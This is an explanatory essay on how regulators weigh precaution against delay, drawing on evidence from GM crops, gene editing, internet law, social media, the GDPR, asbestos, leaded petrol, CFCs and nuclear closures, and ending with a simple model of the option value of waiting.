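Ansink and Wesseler (2009), in *Quantifying type I and type II errors in decision-making under uncertainty*, analysed the costs of approving a harmful GM crop and of holding back a good one. They used a model by the economists Hennessy and Moschini, in which a regulator has to act on incomplete evidence and changing course later is costly. In models of this kind, possible irreversible harm counts for more than an ordinary cost of the same size. With Wesseler and Zilberman's figures for India, each dollar of possible irreversible harm counts as much as $1.63 of ordinary cost.

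The worldwide figures give a rough estimate of how large a possible harm must be to justify another year of bans. Suppose that year would reveal for certain whether the crops do some permanent harm, and that the chance they do is 1 in 100. If the crops turn out to be safe, the year has cost $69 billion. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the harm would exceed about $6.8 trillion. If the true cost of the bans is half as large, the threshold also falls by half.

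People could reasonably imagine a disaster on that scale in 1998, when nobody had much experience with the crops. That is much harder now, because each uneventful harvest makes a hidden catastrophe less likely. Each one also leaves less to learn from waiting another year. The evidence against keeping the bans for decades is therefore much stronger than the evidence against the initial pause.

### Europe's rules for gene-edited plants

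Gene editing lets scientists change a plant's existing DNA at a chosen place, often without adding anything from another species. The best-known tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012. The EU's law on GM crops is older, from 2001, but in July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that it also covered gene editing. A plant with one small edit therefore faced the same requirements as one with an added bacterial gene. According to Regnault-Roger and colleagues, most reported edits are small changes of this kind, which standard tests generally can't tell apart from natural mutations. The United States, Japan, Canada, China and the Philippines had together approved about ten edited varieties by the time Europe changed its rules.

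The EU adopted a new regulation on 17 June 2026. It came into force on 16 July but will apply only from 17 July 2028, the European Commission says, and until then edited plants remain under the old GM rules. The regulation creates two categories:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | More extensive or complex changes |
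| Before sale | Officials verify that the plant qualifies, and it is then exempt from GM law | Risk assessment and authorisation under GM law, with some adjustments |
| Labelling | On the seed | As a GM product |

The European Parliament announced the new rules in *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). At its request, plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't enter category 1, however small the edit. This exclusion reflects the experience with herbicide-resistant weeds better than a rule based only on the size of the edit would, but it also sends useful insect-resistant plants to the slower route.

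The categories are not yet ready to use. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* lists the rules officials still have to write, including what evidence a breeder must supply to show that a plant belongs in category 1. The Commission plans to adopt these rules in early 2028, and the EU's food safety agency will publish guidance alongside them. Small breeders stand to gain most, since they could rarely afford the old procedure, but they can't yet know exactly what the new one will require. Gene-edited farm animals and microbes stay under the older law.

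## What light internet regulation gained, and what regulating later cost

While European governments were shutting out GM crops, the United States chose to leave the commercial internet mostly alone. It held back from new rules, and Congress also protected internet companies from lawsuits that existing law would have allowed.

### Four American decisions

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's message that allegedly defamed an investment firm. Prodigy had advertised its editorial control over its bulletin boards, so the court treated it as a publisher. A service that moderated nothing might have escaped liability, so the ruling gave companies a reason to stop moderating.

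Congress overturned the ruling the next year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which an online service does not count as the publisher of what other people post on it. Courts then read the section broadly. In 1997 an appeals court held that an online service could not be liable for a libellous post even after a complaint, although a bookshop that knowingly keeps selling a libellous book can be. The victim can still sue whoever wrote the post, if that person can be found. *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (Chander, 2014) lists many cases that companies won because of Section 230. One was a negligence claim against MySpace over the sexual assault of a fourteen-year-old girl by someone she had met through the site.

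Section 230 was a small part of a law meant to keep indecent material away from children. The courts struck down the law's indecency restrictions as unconstitutional but left the permissive Section 230 in place.

The Clinton administration set out its general approach in 1997 in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which said that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid "undue restrictions" on online trade. In 1998 Congress added a safe harbour for copyright. A site that hosts users' files generally owes no damages for their infringements if it takes the material down when the copyright owner complains. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of the same year barred taxes on internet access and special taxes on online trade. Many people wrongly believed that it made online shopping tax-free, and Chander thinks the mistake probably helped Amazon and eBay.

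Permissive regulation usually relies on lawsuits to discipline companies after they cause harm. Parker Rogers credited lawsuits with keeping medical devices safe after the FDA relaxed its rules. Websites were lightly regulated, and Section 230 also removed much of the discipline from lawsuits, although copyright owners could still force a site to remove a film clip.

### The Cablevision ruling

These laws applied to the whole country at once, so economists can't compare states that had them with states that didn't. A later court case gave them a better test. In 2006 Cablevision, a cable television company, announced a video recorder that would store customers' recordings on the company's servers instead of in a box at home. Television companies and other copyright owners sued and won in March 2007, but an appeals court reversed the decision in August 2008.

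The case mattered beyond television because cloud-computing companies also store customers' files on remote servers, and some of those files are under copyright. Investors had particular reason to worry because record companies had sued the backers of Napster, a music-sharing service, and the backers had settled for a sum that one estimate put at nine figures.

Lerner and Rafert (2015), in *Lost in the Clouds*, measured the effect of the ruling on venture capital, the money that specialised funds invest in young companies in return for shares. They calculated the share of information technology venture capital that went to cloud companies in each quarter from 2006 to 2010. After the ruling, that share rose by 2.57 percentage points more in the United States than in the European Union, a difference worth about $730 million over two and a half years. Other versions of the calculation produced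 estimates as high as $1.3 billion.

Several checks suggest that the ruling had an effect. Shares in 25 listed companies with cloud businesses beat the market by more than 1 per cent over the two days around the decision. Venture investment in American internet companies as a whole did not rise in the same way. Within cloud computing, investment rose clearly in companies that rent out storage, but the increase was statistically insignificant in those that sell finished software online, which had less to fear from copyright law. Investment also rose more in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, the states where the ruling was binding.

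The size of the effect is much less certain. American cloud companies received an average of $131 million a quarter in investment in the two and a half years before the ruling and $185 million afterwards. That rise adds up to about $540 million, which is less than the lowest estimate. The estimates can exceed the actual rise because they imply that cloud investment would have fallen without the ruling. The $730 million figure implies a fall of about 15 per cent, which seems reasonable during a financial crisis. The $1.3 billion figure implies a fall of more than half, which is hard to believe when cloud computing was just taking off.

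The European evidence is also weak. Lerner and Rafert report that cloud investment in France and Germany declined relative to the rest of the EU after courts in both countries ruled against similar recording services. But their data show no venture investment in French or German cloud companies in the years just before those rulings, so investment could not have fallen below its earlier level. French investment rose to $0.45 million a quarter, but more slowly than elsewhere.

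CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, commissioned the research and helped to fund the 2015 version. Lerner and Rafert nevertheless say they haven't shown a gain to society. Venture capital investment doesn't measure the benefit to users, and the ruling may have cost film and television companies money or discouraged new work. Some of the extra investment may also have come because cloud companies now knew what the law allowed, more than because the law was lenient. Device makers gained similar certainty once the FDA published guidelines on the evidence it wanted.

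### Law, or money and market size?

Chander argues that the laws of the 1990s explain much of America's lead on the internet. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who popularised the phrase "permissionless innovation", makes a similar case and gives much of the credit to the 1997 framework.

The usual explanations for Silicon Valley's success are nearby universities, plentiful venture capital and a Californian rule that lets employees leave for a competitor. *The Legal and Institutional Foundations of Silicon Valley's Technological Innovation* (Stone, 2021), a review of this research, also lists business culture. Chander accepts that such factors explain why Silicon Valley did better than Boston, but doubts that they explain why American companies did better than European and Asian ones. He points to legal obstacles abroad. For example, Google and Yahoo kept their search servers outside Japan because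 they feared that its copyright law made search engines illegal.

Capital is a stronger rival explanation than Chander allows, because the United States also had far more of it than Europe. In Lerner and Rafert's data, American cloud companies received 19 times as much venture capital as European ones before the Cablevision ruling and 21 times as much afterwards, so the ruling explains very little of the gap. The laws of the 1990s could explain more, since they made American start-ups safer to invest in. In that case, the explanations based on capital and law partly overlap.

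Europe's liability rules were also fairly similar to America's. In 2000 the EU protected companies that host other people's material, provided they didn't know it was illegal. Chander himself puts more weight on Europe's copyright and privacy laws. An American start-up could also reach a huge, rich market in one language, while a European one faced a dozen languages and even more legal systems. This advantage matters most for services that become more useful as more people join, because a company that wins a large home market can then expand abroad.

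China does not fit the legal explanation well. Its government censors the internet heavily and holds companies responsible for what users post, yet China has produced some of the world's largest internet companies. It also has an enormous home market and has kept many American competitors out. A country can evidently build an internet industry without permissive law, although few other countries could do it the way China did.

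The legal explanation is most convincing for sites built from users' posts, such as YouTube, Facebook and Yelp. They probably couldn't have grown so quickly if every defamatory review or video had exposed them to a lawsuit. The explanation is weaker for online shops, which could have checked their own catalogues. Chander, whose research Google supported, doesn't claim that the same laws would work everywhere, and he says plainly that the innovation harmed other people.

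### What Facebook did to students

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college before admitting the general public in September 2006. No regulator had to approve it. The staggered launch created a good natural experiment, because some students had Facebook before similar students at other colleges did.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched the dates when Facebook reached 775 American colleges with answers to a national survey of students' health. They used the colleges that did not yet have Facebook as a control group, much as Hansen and Wingender used countries that banned GM crops. The comparison assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have followed the same trend at both sets of colleges.

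After Facebook arrived, students' scores on an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. On a clinical scale, this is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 per cent. Students also more often reported that poor mental health had hurt their academic work.

The harm was larger among students whose age, sex and other fixed traits already put them at risk. Among them, diagnoses of depression, psychotherapy and use of antidepressants all rose, which makes it less likely that students had merely become more willing to say they were unhappy. The most likely cause was comparison with others. Facebook harmed students more if they lived off campus or came from poorer families, and it changed students' beliefs about how much their classmates drank.

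It is less clear how far this applies to social media today. The Facebook of 2004 to 2006 was a much simpler product, and the study covers college students rather than younger teenagers. Effects grew with time on the platform, but the data cover students for two and a half years at most, and people may eventually learn to protect themselves. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could account for about 24 per cent of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, but they say this requires fairly strong assumptions.

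They also don't claim that social media does more harm than good, since they didn't measure benefits such as staying in touch with distant friends and family. Those benefits are unusually hard to value. Economists would normally treat the payment people demand for giving up Facebook as their consumer surplus, but participants in earlier experiments that paid people to use social media less reported greater well-being. If people stay on a service out of habit, or because all their friends are there, what they would pay for it overstates how much it improves their lives.

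Nobody could have shown in time whether allowing Facebook into colleges was a mistake. This study appeared 18 years after Facebook's launch, and it was possible only because the company had expanded gradually.

### Australia's age limit

Australia tried to restrict social media long after almost everyone had started using it. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, though children and parents face no penalty. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed families just before the limit took effect and again about three months later. According to its report *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent.

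The limit therefore removed about one account holder in five. Among children who kept an account, half said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 per cent said it had guessed their age wrong. Children can also use a platform without an account. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that 81.5 per cent of the 803 children in the second survey had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks.

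A smaller academic study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It followed 408 adolescents over a similar period, and more than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. Between 15 and 19 per cent reported using a fake account, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, whom the limit doesn't cover. The difference is consistent with the limit having a small effect, although teenagers also tend to use social media more as they get older.

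Most children told eSafety that their well-being had barely changed, but the age limit has not yet changed behaviour enough to test whether it improves mental health. If leaving social media helped a child as much as Facebook's arrival hurt the average student, and one child in ten gave up an account, average well-being would improve by less than 0.01 standard deviations. A survey of 803 children is far too small to detect that change, so its result is not evidence that social media was harmless.

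There were some early side effects. The share of parents who didn't know their child had recently used social media rose from 23 to 33 per cent, so some children may have become more secretive. Children also used messaging services and online games more often, and a few moved to smaller platforms. But the share of parents who thought children without social media were missing out fell from 43 to 36 per cent. If children join mainly because their friends have, this change in belief could eventually matter more than the number of accounts removed.

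The limit is hard to enforce on an established habit partly because parents have often helped to form it. Most platforms already advised against use by children under 13, but the Royal Children's Hospital's *Why Early Adolescence Matters* reports that most Australian users aged 8 to 12 had opened their accounts with their parents' support. It describes a long-running study of adolescents and concludes that there is value in waiting until they are older.

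The government said in June 2026 that it would double the maximum penalty for platforms that don't comply, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study*. Courts were due to hear legal challenges to the limit in November. eSafety planned further surveys up to the end of 2027, which will provide much more evidence about the effect on children if stricter enforcement removes most of the remaining accounts.

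### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also regulated a mature market. The EU passed it in April 2016 to replace a weaker law from 1995, and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. App developers must ask users' permission before using their data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and must let people see, correct and delete the data held about them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's annual revenue, whichever is higher.

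*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. The number available reached 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then fell by almost a third within a year. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), a summary of the research, puts their combined market share at about 3.3 per cent.

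Janßen and colleagues think that the apps nobody launched were a much greater loss. After the law, the number of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent. How much this hurt users depends on whether developers can predict which apps will succeed. For example, 1,000 developers might each have an idea, ten of which would become hits. If the developers know which ideas are good, a rise in costs that deters half of them will eliminate only weak apps. If they can't tell, it will also eliminate about five of the hits. In the data, the number of new apps that became popular fell by more than 40 per cent, nearly as much as the total, so developers evidently had little idea which apps would succeed.

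The economists then built a model of the app market to estimate what would happen if new apps kept arriving at the lower rate. In the long run, consumer surplus would be 32 per cent lower than without the law, and people would use apps 30.6 per cent less. These figures come from comparing simulated markets with and without the law, and nobody has observed a loss that large.

The law's effect is hard to measure because it covers any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever the developer is based, which leaves almost no unaffected apps for comparison. Janßen and colleagues therefore rely mostly on the change over time. New apps also became rarer in Apple's store, which suggests that a change in Google's own policies was not responsible. But a maturing market would also reduce the number of new apps in both stores, and the decline began in the second half of 2017, months before the law took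 effect. Janßen and colleagues reply that developers could anticipate the law and had no reason to start apps that it would soon make unprofitable.

A survey of 650 German developers partly supports the critics. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Those shares seem low if the law removed a third of the world's apps, especially since German developers were more exposed to it than most. However, the survey missed developers who had gone out of business, and one developer can withdraw many apps. The law probably caused a large part of the decline, but it seems unlikely to have caused all of it.

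Jia, Jin and Wagman found that venture investment in European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones after the law took effect. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites dropped some of the outside companies that supply services such as advertising and visitor tracking. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became more concentrated, and Google gained share. Critics of the big technology companies had welcomed the law, but it helped Google, one of the biggest, at least for a while. Janßen and colleagues note that the fall in the number of suppliers was temporary.

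### The missing value of privacy

All these studies measure the law's harms but not the privacy it was meant to protect. New apps did become less intrusive, with the share asking for at least one kind of sensitive data, weighted by use, falling from 57 to 47 per cent, although part of that fall continued an earlier trend.

If the law removes 32 per cent of consumer surplus, as estimated, people keep 68 per cent. To offset that loss, the added privacy would have to be worth nearly half as much as the surplus they still get from their apps. If the law caused only half of the estimated loss, the added privacy would have to be worth about a fifth of the remaining surplus.

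The estimate of consumer surplus may itself be too high, because most apps are free and advertising supplies about two-thirds of the revenue. Users give up data in exchange for apps, and many don't know how much they are giving away or what happens to it. A person may value an app less after learning that it has been selling their location. The model also leaves out harm to other people, such as friends whose details are in a user's contact list.

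### Too early and too late

People who say the EU regulated data too late point out that 2.8 million apps were already on sale, many of them dependent on personal data, and that Google and Facebook had been collecting such data for more than a decade. Developers had to rebuild or withdraw finished products. People who say the EU acted too early object that the law restricted uses of data before anyone knew how valuable or harmful they would be.

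Both groups can be right, because the law, like the 1962 drug amendments, came late for existing products and early for every product since. For the GDPR, though, the data allow a rough comparison of the two losses. The loss from acting late is the apps that disappeared when the law took effect, which held about 3 per cent of the market. The much larger loss in the economists' model comes from apps that developers never launched, and the law's stringency would cause that loss whenever the law took effect.

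If the EU had passed the same law in 2008, when app stores were just opening, developers would have had few finished apps to withdraw. But launching a new app would have cost more for ten more years, while users would have been protected for that time. Whether that would have been better depends mostly on the value of privacy, which the studies of the law's costs leave out.

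## How often early warnings proved false, and what ignoring true ones cost

Thalidomide, Vioxx and Golden Rice became famous because so much was at stake, so they can't show how often caution turns out to be a mistake. The European Environment Agency, which supplies EU governments with environmental information, looked at a wider range of cases in *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), a collection of 14 histories of hazards such as asbestos, radiation and overfishing. In most of them, authorities acted years or decades after the first credible warning.

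The editors looked for warnings that had proved right. They also asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. A second volume, published in 2013, included a chapter by Hansen and Tickner intended to fill this gap. The chapter was based on research they had first published with a colleague in 2007.

### Sorting 88 alleged false alarms

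Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases in which someone had accused a government of regulating a trivial or imaginary risk. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies, then by national ones, and then against scientific journals. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and there was at least 67 per cent confidence that the risk was not real.

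| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No regulator had acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Two of their four examples of false alarms involved no restrictions. In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a blight to return, and in 1976 it vaccinated 40 million people against swine flu. Officials suspended the vaccinations after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The campaign cost more than $100 million, and the lawsuits probably cost about as much.

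The only restricted products were saccharin, which had to carry a warning label, and food irradiation, which kills bacteria. In 1968 the FDA withdrew permission to irradiate tinned bacon, and it approved no more foods for irradiation until the early 1980s. Nobody has fully estimated the cost of that delay, but the Department of Agriculture calculated that irradiating a tenth of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year.

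### What the count leaves out

Most of the 88 cases came from a few writers who thought that governments were overreacting. For nearly a third, the source cited is the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. These writers presumably picked their most persuasive examples, yet 28 of the risks were real, which damages their case. But a list of alleged overreactions can't show what share of all precautionary rules are mistakes.

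The result also depends on the 32 unresolved cases. If all of them proved harmless, and regulators had acted on each, false alarms would outnumber real risks by 36 to 28. Some already look harmless to other writers. Mazur says in *True Warnings and False Alarms* that research doesn't support the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia, and the magazine Skeptic reports that reputable studies find no causal link between mobile phones and cancer. Hansen and Tickner also counted genetically modified crops as unresolved, despite the crops' good record on human health.

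The "real" category may also include too many cases. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that Hansen and Tickner had counted highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently, but stand by their main result.

A more basic problem is that they asked whether a risk existed, not whether the restriction did more good than harm. A drug with a real side effect can still be worth having. The good medicines that reached Americans late after 1962 could not be counted as false alarms, because nobody had raised an alarm about those particular drugs. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* acknowledges that a general analysis of costs and benefits was beyond the scope of the first volume.

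The sociologist Allan Mazur started from a more neutral list, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book. He took 31 public controversies about health risks from 1948 to 1971, compiled by an earlier researcher, and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Mazur counted warnings, not regulations, and many false warnings never lead to a rule.

The evidence therefore doesn't support the European Environment Agency's claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers. The histories in its *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) are still useful for working out what delay cost, but they are not entirely detached, because the agency deliberately used authors who had been closely involved in their subjects. Herbert Needleman, for example, who co-wrote the chapter on leaded petrol, did some of the main research on how lead harms children.

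### Asbestos

Companies began mining asbestos in Canada in 1879 and had put the fireproof fibre into more than 100 products within 20 years. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, describe a patient whom the London doctor Montague Murray saw in 1899. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people who had been working in his room when he started, but nobody checked what had happened to the other nine. Murray told a government inquiry in 1906 that the disease was now less likely to occur because factories were taking more care over dust.

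People made the same argument for most of the century, and it was hard to disprove because the diseases develop so slowly. Lung cancer typically appears 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathes asbestos dust. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, takes about 40 years. By the time researchers could count the victims of old working conditions, factories had usually become less dusty, and companies could say that the new conditions were safe.

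Britain introduced the first asbestos dust controls in 1931, after a government study found lung scarring in 66 per cent of workers with at least 20 years' exposure. The rules did not cover people who used asbestos products, such as insulation workers, and led to only two prosecutions by 1968. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors had tried to suppress his findings. France banned asbestos in 1997, and Britain and the EU adopted bans over the next two years.

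A 1999 forecast put future mesothelioma cases in the EU at about 250,000 over 35 years. Gee and Greenberg estimate that all asbestos diseases together could kill up to 400,000 people. Most experts already accepted in 1965 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, but the Netherlands did not ban it until 1993. A study for Greenpeace estimated that a ban in 1965 would have prevented 34,000 of an expected 52,600 illnesses and deaths, and saved 41 billion of 67 billion guilders in costs.

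A full account would subtract the benefits of asbestos, which prevented fires and improved brakes. *The Lancet*, a medical journal, argued in 1967 that asbestos could save more lives than it endangered. But American oil refineries had insulated with mineral wool since the 1940s, and substitutes existed for most uses of asbestos by the 1970s. A ban in 1965 might have needed some exemptions, but it would have been unlikely to leave buildings without insulation.

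### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted an additive to stop its new engines from knocking, and chose a lead compound. A chemist warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would collect in busy streets. By 1925 about a dozen workers making the additive had died. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes a government conference that May where industry representatives argued that nobody had shown that the fuel harmed the public. Several public health experts replied that the companies should have to show it was safe.

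A committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to continue the research. The government didn't, and industry paid for all studies of the additive for the next 40 years.

Alcohol also prevented knocking. Thomas Midgley, the chemist who developed the lead additive, had praised alcohol fuel in 1921, although he thought making it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. Once General Motors had invested in lead, he and his boss denied there was any alternative. In Navy tests in 1933, petrol containing 20 per cent alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol.

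In 1973 the EPA ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol, and an appeals court upheld the rules in 1976. Lead also ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to meet clean-air rules, which gave them their own reason to want unleaded fuel. Between 1976 and 1980, lead use in petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent.

Needleman's research in the 1970s linked lead in children's milk teeth to a loss of about five IQ points. If a whole population lost five points, the share scoring below 70 would rise from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that Americans alive in 2015 had lost an average of 2.6 points to lead, or 824 million points in total. It attributes much of the exposure to petrol, but paint and pipes also contributed, so an early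 ban on leaded petrol would have prevented only part of the loss.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as safer refrigerants and later used them in spray cans. The gases barely react with anything near the ground, so ordinary safety tests revealed no danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, break up in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

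The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer was still in dispute. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 per cent cut in the main CFCs by the end of the century. Researchers established that CFCs were causing the hole only after the treaty was signed. Governments then strengthened the treaty to phase the chemicals out, which was easier because manufacturers were developing substitutes.

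In 1988 the EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and produce about $3.6 trillion in benefits for the country. Most of the benefits were skin-cancer deaths avoided far in the future, so the total depends heavily on the discount rate and on how much CFC use would have grown without the treaty. But even if the EPA overestimated the benefits a hundredfold, they would still exceed the cost.

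Even this response came too late to prevent all the damage. Harremoës and colleagues expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the following 50 years. But an earlier ban would have required someone to think of the danger, and apparently nobody had before 1974.

### Closing nuclear plants

Caution about nuclear power probably killed people. *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, says that fear of radiation led the United States to burn coal that killed hundreds of thousands. Hansen and Tickner give good reasons to doubt that fear was the main cause. Utilities had planned or begun 191 reactors by September 1974. By late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, they had deferred 122 of them and cancelled nine, mainly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly.

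Although construction costs are a good reason not to build a reactor, they are a poor reason to close one that already works. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months of Japan's Fukushima accident in March 2011, and closed the last three in 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly data from power plants to estimate how they would have run without the closures. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. An earlier version of the paper estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, and the published version estimates a total cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

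Closing Germany's reactors caused an estimated 1,100 deaths a year, so it saved lives overall only if the reactors would otherwise have caused an accident killing 10,000 people about every nine years. That estimate is too high if keeping the reactors would have led Germany to build less wind and solar power.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear plants, utilities replaced their power with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people then used less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather. It estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014, slightly more than an earlier estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima. The 1,280 figure excludes any deaths from the additional air pollution and the benefit of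 any accident that the closures prevented.

### What made mistakes expensive

Waiting for proof was most dangerous when a product could spread widely before its harm appeared. Seven months was too short for the 1925 committee to detect lead poisoning that built up over decades. By contrast, officials knew within one winter that swine flu had not returned.

Some damage also continued after governments acted. Old asbestos is still in buildings, lead remains in soil, and CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The European Environment Agency suggests treating persistence as a warning sign in itself, since regulators can measure it before they know what harm a substance does. But the possibility of irreversible harm doesn't always favour restriction, because restricting one technology can also cause deaths from coal smoke if people burn coal instead.

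The effect of a restriction depended heavily on what people used instead. Shoppers could buy other sweeteners, so the false alarm over saccharin did little damage. Mineral wool was a much safer substitute for asbestos, but coal was more dangerous than the nuclear power it replaced. Regulators who ignore substitutes will misjudge the effect of a restriction, whether the substitute is safer or more dangerous.

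Companies that profited from asbestos and lead also controlled much of the evidence about them, whereas the scientists who discovered the threat to the ozone layer didn't depend on CFC manufacturers for their data. Mazur found that warnings were more often valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or campaign group. The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to how often it was valid. Judging warnings by their source would have favoured the Yale and Harvard professors who warned about leaded petrol in 1925, but counted against Rachel Carson, who wrote about the pesticide DDT as a journalist and was right that it harmed wildlife.

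## When waiting for more evidence pays

A regulator who delays a new technology has to guess how much they will learn from the delay. Economists have used simple models, which leave out almost every other factor, to work out how that guess should affect the decision.

### A two-period example

Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth *B* in each of two periods. There is a probability *p* that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it causes a single permanent harm, *H*, even if it is later withdrawn. To keep the arithmetic simple, the second period counts as much as the first.

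If the regulator releases the technology at once, society can expect 2*B* − *pH*. If the regulator waits, and the wait reveals the truth, society gets nothing in the first period. In the second it gets *B* if the technology is safe, which is worth (1 − *p*)*B* on average. Waiting is therefore better when

*(1 − p)B > 2B − pH*, or *H > B(1 + p)/p*

If the chance of danger is 10 per cent, waiting is better when the harm exceeds 11*B*. The threshold is 101*B* at 1 per cent and 3*B* at 50 per cent.

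If the harm is 15*B* and the chance of danger is 10 per cent, immediate release is worth 0.5*B* on average and a permanent ban is worth nothing. A regulator who considered only those two choices would release. Waiting is worth 0.9*B*, which is 0.4*B* more than immediate release, and that difference is the option value of keeping the choice open.

If only use can reveal the danger, waiting gives up a period of benefits and produces no evidence. The choice is then between releasing now and never releasing, and releasing now is better until the harm reaches 2*B*/*p*, or 20*B*. For any harm between 11*B* and 20*B*, it is therefore better to wait if a delay would produce evidence, and to release now if it would not.

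Some harms stop when a product is withdrawn. Suppose a dangerous technology does harm in each period it is used, and the regulator withdraws it after the first. If waiting would also reveal whether the technology is dangerous, the second period's outcome is the same whether the regulator releases it immediately or waits. Immediate release is then better if the first period's harm is below *B*/*p*, or 10*B*. If only use reveals the danger, immediate release is better if that harm is below *B*(2 − *p*)/*p*, or 19*B*.

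| Harm at which release stops being the best choice (*p* = 10 per cent) | Waiting reveals the truth | Only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent harm, counted in total | 11*B* | 20*B* |
| Harm that stops on withdrawal, counted in the first period | 10*B* | 19*B* |

Being able to withdraw a product lets a regulator accept almost twice as much harm per period. This ability looks worthless here only because the rows measure harm differently. A permanent harm of 11*B*, spread over both periods, is 5.5*B* a period.

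Real studies also miss some dangerous technologies. If a period of study would catch only half of them, waiting is never the best choice in the permanent-harm case, and the regulator should release the technology if the harm is below 20*B* and ban it if the harm is above that. The study has to catch at least 53 per cent for any level of harm to justify waiting. For a technology with ten periods of benefits ahead of it, 11 per cent is enough, because losing one period matters much less. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, delay brings no gain if it can't resolve the ignorance, and otherwise the size of the gain is an empirical question.

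### Wilderness, and what delay destroys

The idea comes from conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the choice between developing land, which can't be undone, and preserving it, which leaves the option to develop it later. If people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect".

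*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) explains that economists also measure the effect in two ways. Environmental economists count what learning adds to the value of waiting, which is 0.9*B* in the example with a harm of 15*B*. Investment theorists also subtract what immediate release would have earned, which leaves 0.4*B*. Learning can therefore be worth a lot even when delay isn't justified.

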